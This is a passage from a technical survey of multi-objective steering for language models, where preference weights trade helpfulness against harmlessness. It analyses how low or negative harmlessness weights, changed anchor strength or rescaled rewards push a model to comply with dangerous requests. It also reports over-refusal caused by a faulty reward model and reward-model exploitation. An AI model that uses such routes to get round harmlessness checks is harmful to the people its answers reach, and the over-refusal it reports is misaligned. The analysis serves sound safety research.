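Coordinates can also be negative. Many people want less verbosity, and ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ is a natural way to ask for a helpful but brief answer. Applied to helpfulness and harmlessness, the same numbers would reward the model for doing harm. In the filing-cabinet example, the lock-picking instructions score 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, so their reward would be 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4, with more than a quarter of it coming from being harmful. Users can't make this request with ordinary non-negative weights, but a builder who uses directions for safety has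 to block negative coordinates separately.

### The Mistral-7B experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the method only on helpfulness and verbosity, so their results give no direct evidence about harmlessness. They built the reward model on Mistral-7B and trained it on two datasets. *HelpSteer* (2023) supplied 37,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including verbosity. UltraFeedback supplied 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had rated. The reward model's scores ran from 0 to 100.

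The chat model started from the same supervised checkpoint of Mistral-7B that Zephyr-β's developers had trained further with DPO, so Zephyr-β was a direct comparison. In each round after the first, the team drew five directions per prompt, generated 16 answers for each direction and kept one per direction. They used different prompts in alternate rounds so that the model could not memorise its answers, and mixed in about 15% original data to limit forgetting. They ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours.

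The training directions ranged from ⟨1, 0⟩ to ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩, with every angle equally likely. Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward verbosity, because training for helpfulness already makes answers longer. The setting they showcase, ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, lies 37 degrees into this 45-degree range, so the model was trained on directions close to it. A user could also type ⟨0.8, 0.6⟩ or ⟨0.1, −0.995⟩, which are both outside the training range.

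On 2,000 held-out prompts, the model's front lay outside the results of the supervised model, Zephyr-β and SteerLM from the first round onwards, and every further round improved it. However, the reward model that scored these answers had also selected the training answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, the model beat SteerLM but was only roughly level with Zephyr-β. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo judge answers by different criteria. They also warn that if the reward model fails to recognise harmful content, the chat model may learn to produce it.

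### Asking for scores instead of weights

SteerLM, the main competing method in that experiment, takes target scores from the user, such as helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1. As *HelpSteer* describes it, developers train a model to predict an answer's attribute scores and use it to label a large set of existing answers. They then fine-tune the chat model to write each answer when given the question and the answer's labels.

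When users specify target scores, some combinations have no matching answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and the lowest verbosity. A summary of very few words cannot be very helpful, so the training data contain nothing like it, and the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable. Specifying a direction v avoids this problem because some answer always has the highest weighted sum of scores, whatever v is. However, the user can no longer ask for a particular level, such as medium length, and can only set the weight of length relative to helpfulness.

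A model may miss its targets even when they are reachable. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM does not explicitly enforce the requested attributes, and introduces a second version that does. This version samples several answers from the SteerLM model, uses the reward model to estimate how well each matches the requested attributes, and trains the model to favour the best matches.

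Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, also put target scores in the prompt, but they compute the targets from the user's weights. They score every answer in a dataset with each reward model, rescale each reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write the scores after the prompt. They then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these labelled prompts, with both good and bad answers, to teach the model what answers with each score look like.

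Few answers in the dataset were near the Pareto front, so the team had the model generate 20,000 more. They requested the highest score on every quality except one, for which they requested a random score. They then discarded any answer that fell below the 70th percentile on all qualities and trained on the rest.

When a user supplies weights for two qualities, a formula turns them into targets. A quality with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the data. One with a lower weight gets

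target = lowest score + 2 × weight × (highest score − lowest score)

If both rewards ran from −3 to 3, the targets would be:

| Harmlessness weight w | Helpfulness target | Harmlessness target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3 | −1.8 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 |

At w = 0.5 the formula sets the targets for both qualities to the maximum, which probably no answer to a dangerous question can reach. The target at w = 0 is more worrying. In a weighted sum, w = 0 means that harmlessness does not count, but this formula sets the target to the lowest harmlessness score in the training data. A user who meant "I don't care about harmlessness" has therefore asked for something close to the most harmful answer in that data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could set harmful targets, say that every method of this type has the problem, and recommend extra checks and filters.

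On Llama 2 7B, their method achieved a better Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness than rewarded soups and MORLHF. It took 153.2 GPU hours with two rounds of generated data, compared with 622.7 for rewarded soups and 1,477.1 for five MORLHF models.

### Which weights to practise on

Other methods train on the weighted sum itself. At each step the developer draws a preference vector from a distribution p, gives it to the model, and rewards the answer with the sum of its scores weighted by that vector. Training maximises the average of this reward over vectors drawn from p.

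*Panacea* (2024) feeds the weights into the network instead of the prompt. Between the two matrices of a LoRA adapter, B and A, it inserts a diagonal matrix that holds some learned values and, in extra slots, the user's weights multiplied by a learned scale s. For two qualities, the change to a layer is

fixed part + s(1 − w) · b₁a₁ + s · w · b₂a₂

where b₁ and a₁ are the column of B and the row of A that belong to the helpfulness slot, and b₂ and a₂ belong to harmlessness. As in a soup, moving w moves the parameters along a straight line, but Panacea trains the whole line at many values of w. (A November 2026 paper, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), belongs to the same family.)

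The usual choice for p is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of weights that sum to 1. A concentration parameter α decides where they fall. With two qualities, α = 1 makes every w equally likely, a higher α favours the middle, and a lower α favours the ends. The effect on the low-harmlessness end is drastic. For a training set of 30,000 prompts, with one draw per prompt:

| Concentration α | Draws with w below 0.05 | Expected prompts out of 30,000 |
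|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.4% | about 4,300 |
| 1 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 5 | 0.003% | 1 |

The same parameters are used for all these weights, so training will accept worse results on rare weights if that improves results on common ones enough to raise the average. If 5% of draws fall in a difficult region, a change that raises the weighted score by 0.1 everywhere else increases the average as long as it lowers the score in that region by less than 1.9. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) prove a version of this argument in *Which Preferences to Train On?* They show that whenever a region makes up less than half of the draws, a model can raise its average by doing worse there in exchange for equal gains elsewhere.

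In their experiments, no single α suited every pair of qualities. On prompts from the 2022 helpful-and-harmless dataset, α = 5 gave the best front of three settings for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness, where α = 0.5 recovered much of the lost range. So a model trained almost entirely on weights near the middle can sometimes follow the full range, but its developers have to test the extremes to find out whether it does.

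### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues therefore let the distribution change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, writes the weights as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each quality. They train the chat model on the weighted sum of the rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for chat models. Meanwhile, an adversary shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards the weights on which the current model scores lowest.

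The adversary keeps a separate concentration for each quality, and both start at 1. Before each PPO update, the system draws eight weight vectors, generates an answer for each and computes the weighted scores R. It then changes each concentration αᵢ by the rule

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ), where gᵢ is the average of (R − mean R) × (log wᵢ + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on quality i in a given draw, η is 0.1 for two qualities, and cᵢ depends only on the current concentrations and equals 1 at the start. In an example with two draws, the answer at w = 0.1 scores 0.3 and the answer at w = 0.9 scores 0.7. For harmlessness, g is ½[(−0.2)(−1.30) + (0.2)(0.89)], or 0.22, so its concentration falls to 0.978. For helpfulness, g is −0.22, so its concentration rises to 1.022. The average w in the next batch drops from 0.5 to 0.489, slightly closer to the setting where the model scored worse. Hundreds of such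 updates can move the distribution a long way.

The adversary uses a smoothed rank of each score within its batch so that a reward with large values doesn't dominate this calculation. PPO still uses the raw rewards. Lee and colleagues have the adversary adjust a distribution over settings because a single worst setting would change abruptly as the model improved.

However, the adversary responds to low scores, and a low score doesn't always mean the model can improve. In the filing-cabinet example, the best of the three answers has a weighted sum of 4 at w = 0, 1.67 at w = 0.67 and 2 at w = 1. Even a perfect model would score lowest around w = 0.67, so the adversary would assign more training near 0.67 than near 0. MAESTRO thus makes neglect of hard settings less likely but doesn't guarantee much training at the low-harmlessness end.

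In Lee and colleagues' main tests, every method fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. For harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, the averages over five training runs were:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score at any setting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.12 |
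| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO's Pareto front matched or exceeded that of eleven separate MORLHF models, one for each setting, which took 101.94 GPU hours to train. As the harmlessness weight rose, MAESTRO's answer to a question about hunting for fun changed from a list of animals to a refusal. Removing the description of the qualities from the prompt shortened the front at the ends.

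Two of the competing methods, Panacea and Bone Soup, were at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Panacea because they found no code that would run in their setting. They ran Bone Soup without its final step, which moves merged models further from the reference model, because they found that the published code tuned that step on data overlapping the training set. Compute requirements also depend heavily on the setup. Rewards-in-Context needed slightly more compute than soups in this comparison, but used a quarter of the GPU hours that soups did in Yang and colleagues' own experiment.

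MAESTRO's advantage was smaller for summaries, where its hypervolume was barely above Bone Soup's and its average weighted score ranked third. Lee and colleagues traced this to the rewards by counting how often two reward models put a pair of answers in the same order. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, the rate was 26%, well below the 50% expected by chance, so a gain on one usually meant a loss on the other. For the two summary rewards it was 44%, so there was little conflict to balance. A developer can run this check on the starting model before any training to see whether a slider would have much effect.

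### Re-scoring with unfamiliar reward models

A model can learn to score well on one reward model without acquiring the quality it is meant to measure. To test for this, Lee and colleagues took each method's answers from the comparison of harmlessness against helpfulness and rescored them with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front, but the front for Rewards-in-Context dropped well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

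Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to how Rewards-in-Context learns. Its model learns to reproduce answers that received particular scores from particular reward models, so what it learns about a harmlessness score of 2 includes that reward model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning can also exploit such mistakes, but it did so less in this test.

The same test revealed a fault in the harmlessness reward model used in training, which had rewarded refusals of innocent questions. On the 2022 helpful-and-harmless prompts, every method refused such questions at high harmlessness weights, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new harmlessness model penalised these refusals, so on those prompts the high-harmlessness half of every front got worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison, because its prompts are mostly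 harmful and refusing is usually right. The new graders were still reward models, though, and no people judged the answers.

### When the model hardly responds to the weights

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), a 2025 method, also writes sampled weights into the prompt. The model generates two answers, the one with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the winner, and an ordinary DPO update follows. The update uses only which answer won, so a lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 3. If one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness and the other scores 3.9 and −2.1, the first wins at every w, and the model can't learn from the pair how to respond to different weights. MO-ODPO therefore needs a starting model whose answers already differ in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

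When Lee and colleagues reproduced MO-ODPO with LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, the model's answers scored nearly the same at different weights, even after four epochs. They attribute this to their setup, since the original work fully fine-tuned a larger model for longer and reported a wide Pareto front.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, had more success with MO-ODPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF data with Alpaca-7B, it reached a hypervolume of 1.54, ahead of soups at 1.19 and Rewards-in-Context at 1.13. But its individual answers varied so much that the scores at one setting overlapped heavily with those at another. In such a system, changing the weights shifts the average score but may have little effect on any single answer.

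Their remedy, MI-EPO, adds a second loss. For each answer, the system draws an unrelated set of weights and trains the model to make the answer less likely under those weights than under the ones that produced it. Hypervolume rose to 2.70, and the spread of scores at a fixed setting fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The gain was smaller when Qwen3-8B traded off harmlessness against helpfulness on the 2022 helpful-and-harmless data, with hypervolume rising from 1.68 to 1.98. The added loss doesn't use the rewards, so it pushes the model to give different answers at different settings even when one answer is best at all of them. For example, moving a harmlessness slider shouldn't change the answer to the yogurt question.

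He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put weights in the prompt and train with PPO, as Lee and colleagues do, but they also treat the weights as targets. Their method, MOC, adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the preference vector. Suppose the user asks for w = 0 and the model averages 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness. The targets are 1 and 0, so the mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.36)/2 = 0.185, nearly all of it because the model is more harmless than requested. If that exceeds the allowed error, training pushes harmlessness down, which causes the same problem that Rewards-in-Context has at w = 0.

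For harmlessness against helpfulness, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.22, compared with 9.26 for Rewards-in-Context, 9.05 for MORLHF and 8.91 for soups. The results for MOC's eleven settings followed the requested order exactly, while soups reversed one of the 55 pairs of settings. He and colleagues trained MOC on eleven fixed weight vectors spanning the full range, so their successful tests on unseen weights showed only that the model could interpolate between weights used in training.

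### Setting the anchor for a conditioned model

A value of β that works for separate experts can be too high for a conditioned model. Each expert trains on its own reward at full weight, but in a conditioned model, behaviour that is the same at every setting gets each reward only at its average weight, which is one half for two qualities sampled evenly. The pull towards the reference model is then twice as strong relative to each reward. Lee and colleagues derive a correction that multiplies β by the average weight, so 0.2 for an expert becomes 0.1 for the conditioned model.

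Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, show how to change β after training. They train one model on weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and prove that if it is optimal for β, then

new score = (1 − 1/c) × reference score + (1/c) × trained score

is optimal for cβ. The scores here behave like log-probabilities. In the filing-cabinet example, the reference model gives the lock-picking instructions 20% of the time, and the model trained at w = 0 with β = 1 gives them 83% of the time. With c = 2, the formula averages the two log-odds, −1.39 and 1.61, to get 0.11. The share of instructions drops to 53%, the same as if the developer had trained at β = 2. This gives the operator a second control, one that pulls every slider position back towards the caution of the reference model, at the price of running that model alongside the trained one.

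In all these methods, only the chat model receives the user's weights. The reward models score an answer the same way whatever weights the user chooses.

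## Reward models that take the user's weights as input

A developer can also leave the chat model frozen and give the weights to a reward model instead. While the chat model writes, the reward model, which is usually smaller, scores every candidate next token, and the system samples from the combined probabilities. Researchers call this test-time alignment because the steering happens while the model is in use.

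### Scoring one token at a time

The reward models described so far score complete answers, so they are little help in choosing the next word of an unfinished one. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes two workarounds. The first applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text, which is fast but inaccurate because the model was trained only on complete answers. The second writes out a continuation for each candidate token and scores the result, which is slow. One such method took 130.53 seconds to produce 128 tokens with 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 7.28 seconds for GenARM.

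Their autoregressive reward model (ARM) is an ordinary language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards:

r(y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Each token contributes its own term, so the reward for the next token is available immediately. Training uses the same answer pairs and Bradley–Terry fit as other reward models, except that a fixed scale β_r multiplies the gap between the two scores. Log-probabilities can't be positive, but this doesn't matter because only differences between scores count. For example, if a question has two possible answers, scoring 4 and 1, subtracting log(e⁴ + e¹) = 4.05 from both gives −0.05 and −3.05. These are the logs of 0.95 and 0.05, and the gap is still 3. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function can be rewritten in this way.

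DPO fits a chat model relative to one particular reference model. An ARM's training involves no base model at all, so the same ARM can later steer several. With one ARM for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, the rule for the next token is

P(token) ∝ π_base(token) × π_helpful(token)^((1−w)/β) × π_harmless(token)^(w/β)

This has the same form as the ideal model π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), with the ARMs' log-probabilities in place of the rewards. The anchor strength β now applies during generation, and a lower β gives the reward models more influence. As in multi-objective decoding, generating token by token only approximates the ideal model over whole answers.

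### One token by hand

Suppose again that an answer can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpful ARM gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8, the harmless ARM gives it 0.1, and a cautious base model gives it 0.2. At w = 0.1 and β = 1:

- "Sure" gets 0.2 × 0.8^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.130.
- "Sorry" gets 0.8 × 0.2^0.9 × 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.186.
- Dividing by the total, "Sure" has a probability of about 0.41.

The result depends heavily on the base model. Here are the same two ARMs with the cautious base model and with one that opens with "Sure" 80% of the time:

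| Harmlessness weight w | "Sure", cautious base model (20% unsteered) | "Sure", willing base model (80% unsteered) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 73% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |

Even at w = 1, the willing model opens with "Sure" almost a third of the time. A builder who changes the base model has to measure every setting again.

### When two reward models use different scales

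Xu and colleagues tested the two-ARM version, GenARM, on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, using it to steer Alpaca-7B, an early open model fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4 compared the steered answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. GenARM's front was beyond that of rewarded soups and about level with MORLHF's.

In that test, the exponent on harmlessness rose from 0 to 5 as the exponent on helpfulness fell from 1 to 0, so their sum was not fixed at 1. Halfway along, the exponents were 0.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to w = 0.83. Their sum had also tripled, as if β had dropped from 1 to 0.33. Moving along this scale therefore changes both the balance between the qualities and the strength of the steering.

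Separately trained scorers rarely share a scale, which distorts the slider as it did in the filing-cabinet example. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that a scorer's influence on the ranking of candidates is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. If harmlessness scores vary five times as much as helpfulness scores, a harmlessness weight of w = 0.2 acts like 0.56. For systems that compare a batch of candidate continuations, they correct this at each step by subtracting the batch average from each scorer's results and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes each scorer's influence equal its weight.

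This remedy discards information that matters for harmlessness. Harmlessness scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 on an innocent question become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do scores of −20, −10 and 0 on a dangerous one. The new scores therefore don't show that all the candidates for the innocent question are fine and most of those for the dangerous one are not.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps one token-level reward model per quality but replaces the weighted sum. Each quality can adjust a token's score by any amount from zero up to its weight times its reward, and an algorithm changes these amounts until they settle. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the outcome maximises the weighted sum with a stronger penalty for departing from the base model. With two qualities, the usual penalty doubles, and a second penalty applies when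 any token becomes much rarer than in the base model. The second penalty protects variety but also makes it harder to suppress a dangerous opening to a response. At w = 0, harmlessness has no effect on any token.

### One reward model for every setting

GenARM runs an extra model for each quality at every token, and each of those models trains without regard to the others. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaced them with a single ARM that takes the preference vector as input. In each adapted layer, the parameters become

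θ(w) = θ₀ + s · (B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(w)A₂)

where θ₀ is the frozen original and s a fixed scale. The first product is the same at every setting and learns what the qualities have in common. In the second, a linear layer computes the small matrix W₂ from the user's weights, so for two qualities W₂(w) = (1 − w) · M_helpful + w · M_harmless. In their experiments W₁ and W₂ were 4 by 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the thin matrices A and B hold 65,536 parameters, and everything that handles the mixing adds 48. Panacea's adapter, with the user's weights on a diagonal, is a special case. Replacing it with the fuller version raised hypervolume from 101.81 to 113.38.

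The next-token rule now needs only one reward model:

P(token) ∝ π_base(token) × π_θ(w)(token)^(1/β)

At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw a random w, build θ(w) and minimise (1 − w) times the loss on helpfulness labels plus w times the loss on harmlessness labels. Averaging losses rather than rewards changes what w means. When the helpfulness label favours the lock-picking instructions and the harmlessness label favours the refusal, a model that can fit the pair freely minimises the loss by predicting that the instructions win with probability 1 − w. The preferred response then switches at w = 0.5 for every such pair, however large the lead on either objective, whereas with the weighted sum of rewards the filing cabinet example switched at 0.43.

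Xie, Ban and colleagues (*UniARM*, 2026) add a further loss, multiplied by 0.5, whose labels come from the weighted sum. In the filing-cabinet case, the predicted chance that the instructions win becomes (0.6 + 0.5)/1.5 = 73% at w = 0.4 and 0.55/1.5 = 37% at w = 0.45, so the switch returns to w = 0.43. They present the extra loss as a way to reduce overfitting. It raised hypervolume from 123.53 to 129.16.

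UniARM also brings in the weights differently. It starts from a one-sentence description of each quality, converts each description into a vector, and averages the vectors using the user's weights. From that average, small matrices compute a scale γ and a shift η for each feature h in a layer's output:

new h = (1 + γ) · h + η

With γ = 0.25 and η = 0.5, a feature of 2.0 becomes 3.0. Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's separate matrices for each quality learn overlapping features, which they call entanglement, and that adjusting one shared set avoids the problem. For two qualities, the UniARM and PARM adapters have the same number of parameters. Each additional quality adds 16 parameters per layer to PARM's adapter, while UniARM's stays the same size.

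### Scores on helpfulness and harmlessness

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, with 8,000 pairs for training and 1,500 for testing, at eleven weight settings and β = 1. They trained every ARM from Alpaca-7B and scored the answers with two open reward models. The average weighted score, which the papers call mean inner product, is the sum of the two rewards weighted by each setting's weights, averaged over the settings.

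| Method | Hypervolume, 7B chat model | Average weighted score, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B chat model | Average weighted score, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 68.54 | 1.61 | not run | not run |
| Multi-objective decoding | 88.73 | 2.36 | not run | not run |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

They did not run the first two methods at 65B because both require training models of that size. GenARM has a better Pareto front than multi-objective decoding but a lower average weighted score, so it produced good trade-offs, but often for the wrong weights.

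The gaps between the ARMs call for some caution. GenARM's average weighted score was 1.78 here but 0.80 in Lin and colleagues' run of nearly the same test, and that difference is larger than the one between PARM and UniARM here. Xie and colleagues also describe using reward models to label UniARM's training pairs, so the test may favour a model that has learned the errors of the reward models used to score it.

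A model can have a high average weighted score even if its answers don't change with the weights. A model that gave the same answer at all eleven settings, scoring 3 on both qualities, would average 3, which is higher than PARM's 2.75.

### How closely the answers follow the weights

Better evidence would show what happens to the answer as the slider moves. Xie and colleagues print answers and scores for two prompts at all eleven settings. The first is a question that assumes a sexual slur about single white women is true. Some of the scores were:

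| Harmlessness weight w | PARM: helpfulness | PARM: harmlessness | UniARM: helpfulness | UniARM: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.63 | −15.69 | 8.00 | −22.87 |
| 0.1 | 7.68 | −21.12 | 8.00 | −22.87 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | 12.31 | −0.36 | −8.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | −7.65 | 0.96 | −7.31 |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 16.00 | 1.10 | 7.96 |
| 0.8 | −2.68 | 14.31 | −4.21 | 15.56 |
| 0.9 | −2.26 | 14.25 | −4.46 | 17.50 |
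| 1 | −2.85 | 15.81 | −5.18 | 19.00 |

With PARM, lowering the helpfulness weight from 1.0 to 0.9 (raising w from 0 to 0.1) made the answer more helpful and more harmful. Raising w from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the harmlessness score by 20 points. Above w = 0.7, the harmlessness score saturated, staying between 14 and 16. Xie and colleagues attribute all three results to entanglement. Saturation has a simpler explanation, since an answer that already rejects the slur has little harm left to remove. The reversals are more worrying, but with one answer per setting, it is hard to tell whether they come from a fault in the method or from chance.

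On this prompt, UniARM's harmlessness never falls as w rises, though its answers at w = 0 and w = 0.1 are identical. Its smoother response also means that it gives harmful answers over more of the range of w. Its harmlessness score first rises above zero at w = 0.7, whereas PARM's did so at 0.4 before falling back. On the second prompt, about vandalising a classroom, UniARM's answer at w = 0 was more harmful than PARM's, scoring −44.25 against −34.50. Closer control makes answers more harmful at low settings as well as less harmful at high ones, so an operator can't assume that a model that tracks the weights more closely is safer.

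### Weights stated and weights inferred

In all these systems the user states the weights. *MATO* (2026) calls this explicit personalisation, as opposed to implicit personalisation, where the system first has to infer the preferences. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, infer weights from 10 to 20 choices between pairs of answers. They write a user's reward as

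r_user(y) = λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …

This reward model has the same form as the weighted sum, but no one names the qualities φ in advance. Instead, training finds a few scoring functions that together explain the choices of many people. The system then repeatedly asks a new user to choose between the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain under its current estimate of λ, and refits λ by logistic regression after each choice. With pairs picked this way, 15 choices were enough to match what random pairs achieved with more than 40.

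In one test, 28 volunteers each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set λ, and the last 15 compared GPT-4o's default answer with a personalised version. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). In a separate test on PRISM data, mostly annotated by AI, answers based on weights inferred from five choices beat unpersonalised answers in 76.7% of comparisons, while answers based on instructions that participants had written for themselves did so in 61.9%. This agrees with the earlier finding from PRISM that people's stated priorities poorly predict the answers they choose.

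A user who states w knows what they are lowering, and the operator can reject a harmlessness weight below a set minimum. With inferred weights, there may be no separate harmlessness weight to check. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the factorisation is not unique, since mixing the functions φ and adjusting λ to compensate gives exactly the same rewards. Suppose training happens to find φ₁ = helpfulness + harmlessness and φ₂ = helpfulness − harmlessness. A user with λ = (0.5, 0.5) then has a helpfulness weight of 1 and a harmlessness weight of 0, and at λ = (0.4, 0.6) the harmlessness weight is −0.2. An operator could not tell this from the values of λ alone.

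*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) requires the λs to be non-negative and sum to 1, which would allow both of these lists. It also criticises earlier factorisation methods for treating each user's weights as a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. This omission matters more for harmlessness than for formality, because a person who picked a few blunt answers for their style could get a model that is less cautious on dangerous questions, though nobody decided it should be. An operator who wants to decide how much harmlessness counts has to add a separately trained harmlessness reward to the inferred sum and fix its weight.

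### One small model in front of a large one

These reward models are attractive in practice because they can be much smaller than the models they steer. Lin and colleagues used a 1.1-billion-parameter PARM to steer a frozen 7-billion-parameter chat model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Generating 512 tokens took 38.96 seconds, compared with 48.39 seconds with three separate ARMs. With a single general reward, Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter ARM improved a 70-billion-parameter model's win rate by more than 70% of the gain from training the large model with DPO. The operator still needs preference data and must train the small model. *MATO* lists the cost of token-level reward models as a drawback when people's preferences keep changing.

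Steering a large model towards harm takes equally little compute. Anyone who can read an open model's token probabilities can train a small ARM on helpfulness labels alone, or run a PARM at w = 0. At that setting, Lin and colleagues' system answered a question about committing insurance fraud with a list of methods. They write in their impact statement that no consequence of the work needs highlighting. Xie and colleagues recommend adding safety filters.

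The base model never receives w, so it cannot enforce a limit on w. An operator has to apply the limit where the reward model is called, by having the server raise any w below the limit before computing θ(w). If the service stores a merged reward model for each setting, it has to leave out the forbidden settings.

A limit on w also gives little protection if the caller can change β. With the willing base model from the worked example and w fixed at 0.5, the probability of "Sure" is 6% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 79% at β = 10, where the steering has almost no effect. The steering is also lost if the reward model fails to load and the base model answers alone, so the service should return an error in that case.

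## What happens as the harmlessness weight approaches zero

A slider that sets the harmlessness weight anywhere from 0 to 1 lets a user turn harmlessness off. In the ideal model, each answer y has a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), which determines what happens as the harmlessness weight approaches zero. Lee and colleagues use this formula for a model that reads the weights in its prompt, so it applies to conditioned models as well as to models trained for a single w.

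### How often the model complies

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in only two ways, by complying or by refusing. Complying leads by Δhelp points on helpfulness, and refusing leads by Δharm points on harmlessness. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for the other and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of complying = reference log-odds + [(1 − w)Δhelp − wΔharm] / β

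The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when p is 90%. The reference log-odds are the model's log-odds before this training, and the term in brackets is the difference between the two weighted sums.

For example, a reference model that complies 10% of the time has log-odds of complying of −2.2. If Δhelp is 1 and Δharm is 2, the bracket is 1 − 3w.

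| Harmlessness weight w | Bracket, 1 − 3w | Complies, β = 0.5 | Complies, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 0.22 | 15% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 31% | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 45% | over 99.9% |

At w = 1/3, the weighted sums for complying and refusing are equal, so the model behaves like its reference whatever the value of β. At lower w, it complies more often than the reference. Each further decrease of 0.1 in w multiplies the odds of complying by 20 at β = 0.1, but only by 1.8 at β = 0.5.

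The log-odds of compliance are linear in the harmlessness weight w all the way to zero, so compliance does not jump there. At β = 0.1, nearly all of the increase happens before w reaches 0.1. Lowering w from 0.3 to 0.2 raises compliance from 23% to 86%, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 adds less than one percentage point.

Even odds come at

w = (Δhelp − β · L) / (Δhelp + Δharm)

where L is the reference model's log-odds of refusing, here 2.2. With a very small β this reduces to the switching formula from the filing-cabinet example. A cautious reference moves the point down, to 0.26 in this case. A reference that complied 90% of the time would move it up to 0.41. At β = 0.5 the formula gives a slightly negative number, so no setting on the slider makes this model more likely to comply than to refuse.

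### The scale behind the weight

Rescaling a reward moves the switching point, as the filing-cabinet example showed, and can change behaviour drastically. If the harmlessness scores double, Δharm becomes 4, and at β = 0.1 the even-odds point falls from 0.26 to 0.16. A user who leaves the slider at 0.2 then gets compliance 10% of the time instead of 86%. The developer has to fix β and both reward scales before a harmlessness weight has a definite meaning.

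At w = 0, the scale of the harmlessness scores has no effect, but the scale of the helpfulness scores still matters. Doubling the helpfulness scores then has the same effect as halving β. At w = 0 and β = 0.5, doubling them raises compliance from 45% to 86%.

One common remedy rescales each reward by its lowest and highest values, so that it runs from roughly 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues explain that MO-ODPO does this because the reward that varies most would otherwise decide which answer is preferred. The remedy is sensitive to outliers. Suppose helpfulness scores run from −2 to 2 and harmlessness scores from −4 to 4, and that complying leads by 1 on helpfulness but trails by 2 on harmlessness. Both gaps become 0.25 after rescaling, so the weighted sums tie at a harmlessness weight of w = 0.5. If one terrible answer to another question scores −12 for harmlessness, the harmlessness range doubles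 and that gap shrinks to 0.125. The tie moves to w = 0.67, so the model favours complying over a wider range of weights.

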